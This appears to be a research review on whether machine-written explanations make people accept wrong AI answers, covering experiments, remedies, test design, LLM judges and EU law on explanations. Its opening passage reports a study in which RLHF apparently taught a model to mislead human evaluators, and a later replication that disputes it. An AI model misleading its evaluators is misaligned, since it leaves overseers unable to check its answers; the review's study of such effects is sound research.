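In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, people judged whether a model's outputs were right, both before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They had between 3 and 10 minutes for each judgment. After the training, their false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they judged to be right, rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

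Later work casts doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs in the training setup. They argue that the bugs made the setup unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit, and that this may account for much of the result. After correcting the problems, they repeated one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim.

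The original numbers are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary training does. One failed replication does not rule out the effect, and Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The size of the effect in models people use is still unknown.

It is also uncertain how much this training contributes to the effects of explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* speculates that the one-sided explanations were persuasive because the model that wrote them had been trained to satisfy users. But the experiment did not test explanations from a version of the model without that training, and the instruction to explain why each answer was correct could have produced one-sided texts by itself.

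## Whether opposing arguments, sources and warnings reduce the harm

A one-sided explanation gives readers reasons to accept an answer and none to reject it. Researchers have tried to correct this by adding opposing arguments, linking to sources, slowing readers down and attaching warnings. Most of their experiments measure whether people accept fewer wrong answers. Few of the remedies give people information about the model that produced the answer.

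### Arguments for and against the answer

Readers who see a case for each possible answer can compare the cases, and the one for the wrong answer should usually be weaker. In the study with exam problems, people who read two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers, though this could have been due to chance.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested sources and opposing arguments on fact-checking in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written from Wikipedia to be hard to check. One group of 16 saw only the claims. With each claim, a second group saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, a fourth saw both, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

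| What readers saw with the claim | Readers' accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Readers' accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Arguments on both sides raised readers' accuracy by 21 points where the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points where it was right, compared with the one-sided explanation. Both differences were significant, although each group made only about 70 judgments on claims with wrong verdicts. At these rates, readers are more accurate overall with the one-sided explanation whenever the model is right more than 60% of the time. For a model that is right 78% of the time, the two-sided version is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times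 as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Readers' comments show how the opposing arguments helped. Most often, people compared how convincing the two sides were. In about a quarter of cases, both texts led to the same conclusion because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong side, which gave readers a useful clue. A language model that follows instructions better would remove that clue.

Presenting arguments for and against a claim also fails when one argument contains an invented fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for career wins. ChatGPT's supporting argument repeated this, while its opposing argument gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which rank is correct.

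The Wikipedia passages worked about as well as the two-sided arguments, but readers took 2.5 minutes per claim with them, compared with 1.0 with the one-sided explanation. Readers who saw both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes and did not get the advantages of both. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for readers who saw only the passages.

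### A second model that disagrees

An opposing argument may have more effect if it comes from a model that reached a different answer. In *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), 178 people judged whether 20 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with the help of a classifier that was wrong about eight of them. The explanations highlighted words that LIME identified as supporting the classifier's prediction. Some participants also saw the opposite prediction from a second classifier, with the words that supported it.

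People who saw the disagreement between models accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw one explanation, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also accepted fewer wrong predictions than people who saw words for and against the prediction from the first classifier alone.

However, people may have paid less attention to the classifier. People who worked without help agreed with it at 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.34 among people who saw one explanation, but with the dissenting explanation it fell back to about the level of people who had never seen the predictions.

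People lost no accuracy by ignoring the classifier in this experiment, because it was right about only 60% of the chosen reviews and people working alone were right about 61%. On the full collection of reviews, the classifier was right 87% of the time, while people in an earlier study were right at most 62% of the time, so ignoring it there would lower people's accuracy by about 25 points.

The two classifiers disagreed on only a tenth of the reviews. To get dissenting explanations for other cases, Reingold and colleagues retrained a model on each case until its prediction changed, which worked for roughly 80% of them. But if researchers can produce a dissent for almost any prediction, a dissent is no longer evidence that a particular prediction is doubtful. The same problem arises when someone instructs a language model to argue against every answer.

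### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources let readers check an answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people each answer eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI assistant that was wrong half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

| What readers saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
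|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The gaps are negative because the wrong answers to the chosen questions sounded more likely than the right ones. Sources without an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers but led people to accept more right ones. At these rates, adding an explanation helps readers who have sources if the model is right more than about 57% of the time.

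Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any of the linked sources. When people did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question but still accepted most of the wrong answers. They rejected 37% of them, compared with 24% when they didn't open a source. Some of this difference may be because more careful people are more likely to check.

The researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant, but links from AI systems are sometimes fake or irrelevant. Among people who saw no explanation, sources raised confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 even when the AI's answer was wrong. Such links might therefore raise people's confidence without helping them find the error.

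Contradictions within an explanation can expose an error without any outside information. Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not add the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

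Si and colleagues likewise found that contradictions were the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong verdict from ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This would help only when explanations contain them, so it would help less with a model that defends wrong answers more coherently.

### Making readers think first

People may accept wrong answers because they don't examine the explanation at all. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick judgments. The study used a simulated AI, not a language model. Its 199 participants chose low-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in photographs of meals. Some had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to choose before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

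These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Those who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested plans written by AI and also found that users did not prefer the most effective design. The design that reduced overreliance most did not increase mental effort, but users thought a different one was more helpful.

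Less overreliance does not mean better judgment, because people may also reject more right answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects with 400 participants, who answered LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Some participants saw one of three additions or changes to the advice:

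- a disclaimer that reminded them to verify the information;
- red highlighting on words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability;
- an argument for an answer that did not state the answer itself.

The results for the LSAT questions cover cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Type of advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
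| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also followed right advice less often, but those drops could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved this ratio (p = .04), and that could easily be a chance result because it was one of 12 comparisons across the two tasks. None of the changes improved the ratio for the jars.

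The disclaimer was also the same for every answer, so participants could not use it to tell which answers were wrong. It may have prompted them to check the reasoning. But each participant saw it at most four times, and people who see the same warning every day tend to stop noticing it.

Leaving the answer implicit had greater drawbacks. In the jar task, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and the share who moved their estimate towards good advice at all fell from 91% to 67%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time spent on their first estimate. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more when people made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one.

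### Whether the explainer can prevent the problem itself

Ajwani and colleagues make three recommendations for using language models as explainers:

1. Have the explainer provide evidence for people to weigh, without recommending an answer.
2. Have it argue for several possible answers.
3. Give it as many of the deciding model's internal signals as possible, especially for difficult decisions.

They did not test these recommendations. The fact-checking study supports the first two as ways to reduce acceptance of wrong answers, though people took longer or were less accurate when the answer was right. The implicit answers in the LSAT experiment were not examples of evidence without a recommendation, because the text still argued for one answer without stating it.

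Ajwani and colleagues also claim that the problem "cannot be fully guardrailed at the LLM level". They argue that persuasive explanations draw on abilities that language models need for ordinary work, such as leaving out minor facts, writing confidently and rephrasing a problem to make it easier to understand.

This is a good reason not to try to remove those abilities. However, an explainer could keep them all, check the answer first, and warn the reader if it seems wrong. Ajwani and colleagues themselves suggest that blocking a limited set of persuasion strategies could prevent most of the problem, which makes the stronger claim seem less certain.

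The claim is probably still correct, because an explainer can only warn about errors it detects. Some questions are too hard for it, and others depend on facts nobody has yet, such as whether a loan applicant will default.

The paper concludes that developers should avoid using language models to explain wrong answers. Taken literally, this advice is not much help, because a developer who knew which answers were wrong would correct them. Si and colleagues make the more practical suggestion of showing an explanation when the answer is likely to be right and the source passages when it is likely to be wrong. This requires a reliable estimate of uncertainty that does not come from the explanation.

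### A separate warning about unusual inputs

One such estimate could come from the input data. Lukassen and colleagues propose showing a warning before the narrative when a model's inputs are unlike its training data, because narratives made LLM judges less likely to notice that electricity forecasts were based on false data.

An ordinary program could produce the warning by comparing each input with the range of past values. This simple check would have caught the false data in the experiment. The language model would have no part in the check, so it could not soften the result, but its narrative might still reassure a reader who had seen the warning.

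Checking each input separately would miss unusual combinations, such as a consumption figure that is normal for August but appears in January. It could also produce many false alarms. The forecasting model has nine inputs, so if each triggered a warning for the most extreme 2% of its past values, up to 18% of ordinary weeks could have a warning. People might then learn to ignore the warnings. An unusual input doesn't always lead to a wrong prediction, and many wrong predictions come from ordinary inputs. Lukassen and colleagues have not tested the proposal with people or with LLM judges.

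### What the remedies tell readers about the model

Suppose a lender's classifier uses only postcode, and it rejects an applicant. A language model that has seen only the application then writes arguments for and against the decision. It cites a low income as a reason to reject the applicant and a steady job as a reason to accept them. These arguments may help a loan officer judge whether the applicant would repay. But neither mentions postcode, so the officer is no better able to predict how the classifier will treat the next applicant.

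Readers may not notice when a two-sided text isn't based on how the AI reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, readers said that 72.4% of the two-sided texts helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, but a different model had written those texts without any information about that process.

Sources can also give people the impression that a response shows how the model reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its responses gave an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Two of the nine thought so because of the sources. In the main experiment, the answers came from ChatGPT but the links came from another system, Perplexity AI, so the links could not show where the answers had come from.

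An explainer without access to the model's reasons could at least disclose this, for example by writing, "These are reasons someone might reject this application. I have no information about why the classifier rejected it." This would avoid a false statement about the model even when the explainer cannot tell whether the answer is right. Some readers might still assume the classifier used those reasons.

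Telling readers what the classifier used requires information from the classifier. The highlighted words in the hotel-review study provided some of this information because LIME estimated them from each classifier's behaviour. The red highlighting in the LSAT experiment used information from inside GPT-4o, but it showed which words the model was uncertain about, not why it favoured an answer.

Of Ajwani and colleagues' three recommendations, only the third addresses this need. In Geng and colleagues' credit-risk experiment, language models rarely guessed a classifier's most important features but copied them almost perfectly from a correct ranking, which suggests that the recommendation could work. Raw signals are harder to use. Ajwani and colleagues note that language models still struggle to summarise the activity of individual neurons, and that too much detail about a model can make people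 worse at noticing its mistakes.

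## How machine-written explanations should be tested

Suppose a lender's classifier uses only postcode and approves an applicant with a high income and heavy debts, who later defaults. A language model that has seen only the application and the decision writes that the high income makes the loan safe. This explanation misleads people about whether the decision was sound and how the classifier made it, but it could do well on most of the measures researchers commonly use.

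### What the common measures can show

Most of the examples in the last column concern this applicant.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show | A misleading explanation that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincingness | Whether readers find the case for an answer persuasive | Whether the answer is right, or the reasons are the model's | "The high income makes this a safe loan." |
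| Satisfaction | Whether readers like the explanation | Whether they learned anything from it | "The system weighed all the relevant factors." |
| Stated trust | How readers feel about the model | Whether they rely on its right answers more than its wrong ones | A fluent, neutral text that cites income for every approval |
| Task accuracy | Whether readers make more right decisions overall | Whether they accept more of the model's errors | Any text that makes readers accept every answer from a model that is usually right |
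| Acceptance of wrong answers | Whether readers catch the model's errors | Whether they also reject right answers, and what they believe about the model | "The classifier looked at income and ignored the debts." Readers reject the loan but think the classifier uses income. |
| Fidelity | How often a stated rule matches the model's outputs | Whether the model uses the features in the rule | "It approves people with high incomes", where income and postcode nearly always agree |
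| Simulatability gain | Whether readers predict the model better on the chosen cases | Whether the answer is right | "It approved this applicant because people in this postcode usually repay." Readers predict the classifier well but accept a bad loan. |

A test needs to measure both how often readers accept wrong answers and how much an explanation improves their predictions of the model's output (simulatability gain), because the first is about the answer and the second is about the model. It also needs to measure how often readers accept right answers, because an explanation that made them reject everything would score perfectly on wrong ones.

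Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because researchers usually don't know what a model relied on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers instead use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Mayne and colleagues add that many tests work by tricking a model or catching it in a reasoning error. These failures become rarer as models improve, so the tests gradually stop revealing anything. Researchers can avoid both problems by building a classifier whose reasons they already know.

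### A test with a planted feature

The test could work as follows:

1. Researchers write two simple lending classifiers. One approves people by postcode alone and the other by income alone.
2. They select past applicants for whom both classifiers give the same answer. Half of these answers are wrong, judging by whether the applicant repaid.
3. A language model explains each answer in response to a neutral request, with no instruction to persuade.
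4. Each participant sees the answers of one classifier and decides whether to accept each of them.
5. The participant then predicts that classifier's output for new applicants. For some of them, income and postcode point in opposite directions.

The second classifier is a necessary control. An explainer that sees only inputs and answers gets the same information about both classifiers, so it has no basis for explaining them differently. If it always cites income, it will be right about one and wrong about the other. It would look faithful in a test with only the income classifier, just as an explainer that always cited postcode would in a test with only the postcode classifier.

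The high share of wrong answers follows *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, which points out that people who trust a nearly perfect model are rarely wrong, whatever explanation they read. However, so many wrong answers may make participants more suspicious than they would be of a better model. The study also gave every participant the same four problems, so the groups could be compared on identical questions, and four more drawn at random, so the result didn't depend entirely on the shared ones.

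Researchers should collect several explanations of each case, using several wordings of the request, rather than relying on one. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same language model can explain the same input differently from one run to the next, and that removing a comma from the input can change the model's output.

Participants would be divided at random into four groups, or arms:

- **No explanation.** Participants see only the application and the answer.
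- **Placebo.** They also see a text of similar length and tone that contains no information about the applicant or the classifier.
- **Outside explainer.** They see an explanation from a language model that had only the application and the answer.
- **Explainer with access.** They see an explanation from the same language model, which this time also had the classifier's rule.

If the outside explainer's texts have the same effect as the placebo, their content does not cause that effect. Any difference between the last two arms comes from giving the explainer information about the classifier.

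*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends showing people only explanations that have already passed a check for faithfulness, since a study of unfaithful ones may measure only a placebo effect. This is good advice for testing whether faithful explanations help, but a test for harm has to include unfaithful ones, and the placebo arm addresses the survey's concern. Researchers should still compare every explanation with the planted rule beforehand to know which ones are unfaithful.

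### What would count for and against the claim

To support the claim that explanations mislead people while seeming to help, a study needs to show both an apparent benefit and a harm. The benefit could be higher trust, satisfaction, confidence or overall accuracy with the outside explainer than with no explanation.

The outside explainer misleads people about the answer if they accept more wrong answers with it than without an explanation. It misleads them about the model if they become worse at predicting the postcode classifier's output when income and postcode point to different answers. The two harms should be judged separately, because the fourth kind of explanation, which gives the true reasons, could let people predict the classifier well and still lead them to accept more wrong answers.

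A result that is not statistically significant does not count against the claim, since the study may have been too small. Researchers should decide beforehand how large a harm would matter, for example a rise of five percentage points in acceptance of wrong answers, and then check whether the data rule it out. Similarly, Lukassen and colleagues treated differences of up to roughly five points in either direction as negligible, and would have concluded that there was practically no effect if at least 95% of the probability fell within that range. When they compared judges who had narratives, SHAP values and accuracy figures with judges who had only the input data, the share was 34.8%, so a meaningful effect remained possible.

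### How many people the test needs

The number of judgments needed in each arm to detect a difference between two acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. In the experiment with exam problems, people accepted 54.2% of wrong answers without an explanation and 58.0% with a one-sided explanation. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 2,700 judgments of wrong answers per arm. The experiment had about 100 per arm, enough to detect a difference of about 19 points.

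The formula assumes that all judgments are independent, but a trusting person tends to accept many answers. If each person judges m wrong answers, and two judgments by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the required number of judgments is larger by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the requirements are:

| Wrong answers judged by each person | Judgments per arm | People per arm |
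|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 870 |
| 8 | 4,500 | 570 |
| 20 | 7,800 | 390 |

With four wrong answers per person, the four arms would need about 3,500 people in total. Using more wrong answers per person would reduce the number of people needed, but never below about 270 per arm at this correlation, and tired participants may stop reading carefully.

Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer judgments. A rise of 10 points would take about 380 independent judgments per arm, or about 120 people judging four wrong answers each. If explanations have no effect, ruling out a rise of five points would take about 1,230 judgments, or 400 people.

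Judgments of the same question also resemble one another. Lukassen and colleagues allowed for this with a statistical model that gave each forecast its own level of difficulty. A study with human participants should likewise allow for differences between questions and between people. Recruiting more people can't make up for a small number of questions, because thousands of judgments about the same four wrong answers would mainly provide information about those four.

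### How the choice of test cases changes the verdict

Suppose a classifier judges applicants by postcode alone, and judging them by income would give the same decision for 95% of them. Without an explanation, readers correctly predict the classifier's decision for 75% of those applicants and for 50% of the rest. After reading an explanation that cites income, they predict by income alone. Their accuracy rises from about 74% to 95% on a random sample of applicants, but falls from 50% to zero on applicants for whom income and postcode give different decisions.

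Both figures are correct, but reporting only the first would suggest that the explanation was excellent, and reporting only the second would exaggerate how often it causes mistakes. Researchers should report both, along with how common each kind of applicant is.

Mayne and colleagues describe further problems with the choice of cases. Changing one feature at a time can miss how features work together, as when a model rejects people only if they have both low income and high debts. Changing too much can turn the test into one of general knowledge. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. The reader then has to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation does not mention.

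The test questions that work best for one reader may not work best for another. Hong and Roth found that the weaker of their two LLM judges usually gained most from explanations when the follow-up question replaced a word with a related one. Changing a quantity was among the most reliable ways to produce a gain for the stronger judge. When the follow-up question added context, the stronger judge had less room to improve because it already predicted 62.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

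Hong and Roth consider question types that produce larger gains to be more informative. Choosing cases on that basis would favour the conclusion that explanations help. It would be fairer to choose, before seeing any results, cases where a true explanation and a plausible false one lead to different predictions.

### Whether LLM judges can replace people

Using language models as participants would make a test of this size affordable. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier human study, using seven language models as participants. In the original study, people read explanations of a program's predictions about whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether chemicals were safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, then predicted the program's output in new cases and rated their confidence.

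The two best language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. Qwen matched people on all the results about predictions, but every model did worst on those about confidence. This gap is serious because a test of misleading explanations must also measure false confidence.

Matching six out of nine results is also weak evidence. If each result had only two possible outcomes, random guessing would match at least six about a quarter of the time, so about two of seven models would be expected to do so by chance. The original study may also have been in the models' training data, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge. That study compared two styles of explanation, so it doesn't show whether false explanations mislead language models and people to the same extent.

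People's individual predictions are harder for an LLM judge to reproduce than their overall results. In Hong and Roth's study, an LLM judge made the same yes-or-no prediction as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Random guesses would match about half the time. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) still uses a language model as the reader and measures faithfulness by the accuracy of its predictions. Such a score needs the same baseline as the simulatability gain.

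A language model might instead inspect the explanations for faults. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this with 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical one. Three judge models first assessed the altered step after reading the steps before it, then looked for the error in the whole solution. The researchers also gave the judges the original solutions to see how often they raised false alarms.

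| Judge | Altered steps flagged | Correct steps flagged | Altered solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The judges were fairly good at assessing a single step, but they flagged around half of the correct solutions. If one solution in ten contained an error, about four in five of the solutions flagged by o4-mini, the best judge, would have no errors. The judges identified the exact altered step in only 56 to 68% of solutions.

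The judges were worse at noticing omissions. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still rated completeness at around 3 out of 4. The exact size of the error is uncertain because the reference scores for completeness came from GPT-4.1, which was also one of the judges. But the result suggests that judges may miss one-sided explanations, which mislead mainly by leaving things out.

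An LLM judge can also agree with people on most texts and still miss most of the cases it is meant to detect. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), language models answered questions that contained a planted hint, and LLM judges decided whether the written reasoning mentioned it. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with human annotators 80% of the time but found only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint. The published error rates imply that about 16% of the texts mentioned it, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 84% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with people 87% of the time but, by the same calculation, found only about a quarter of the texts that mentioned the hint.

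Newer judges are probably better at all of this, but no judge can tell from the sentence "the high income makes this a safe loan" whether the classifier used income, because the text does not contain that information. In the proposed test, a language model could reliably do the smaller job of listing the features each explanation names, so that a program can compare them with the planted rule. Language models could also help researchers try out the questions in advance, but researchers would still need human participants to measure how many wrong answers people accept.

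### What European law asks of an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, and that handing over an algorithm alone is not enough (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025, a press release on the judgment in case C-203/22). The Court added that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

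A plausible but unfaithful account would not meet this standard. If a classifier used postcode, a letter citing low income does not describe the procedure it applied. An input-output explanation could meet the standard only by luck. If the letter also stated that a higher income would have led to approval, anyone able to run the classifier could disprove that claim by changing only the income.

The customer usually can't do this. According to the judgment's headnote, reproduced in Polit-X's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case also concerned how to verify the accuracy of the information provided. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court could test an explanation against the classifier, but the press release does not prescribe a test or a required level of accuracy.

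Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *EU AI Act*, creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision significantly affects a person and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk notes in *Article 86* that the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

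Unlike the Court's judgment, Article 86 does not refer to the procedure "actually applied". A false account of the classifier is hard to describe as meaningful, but a lender could more easily argue under Article 86 that it had met its duty without explaining what produced an automated score. It could state that a loan officer considered the score and give the officer's own reasons.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. That is the general application date in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended law, and Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, along with most of the duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027.

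The same regulation exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Read literally, the exemption may keep a private lender's existing classifier outside Article 86 for years. For now, a rejected applicant therefore has a stronger claim under the data-protection rules that the Court interpreted.
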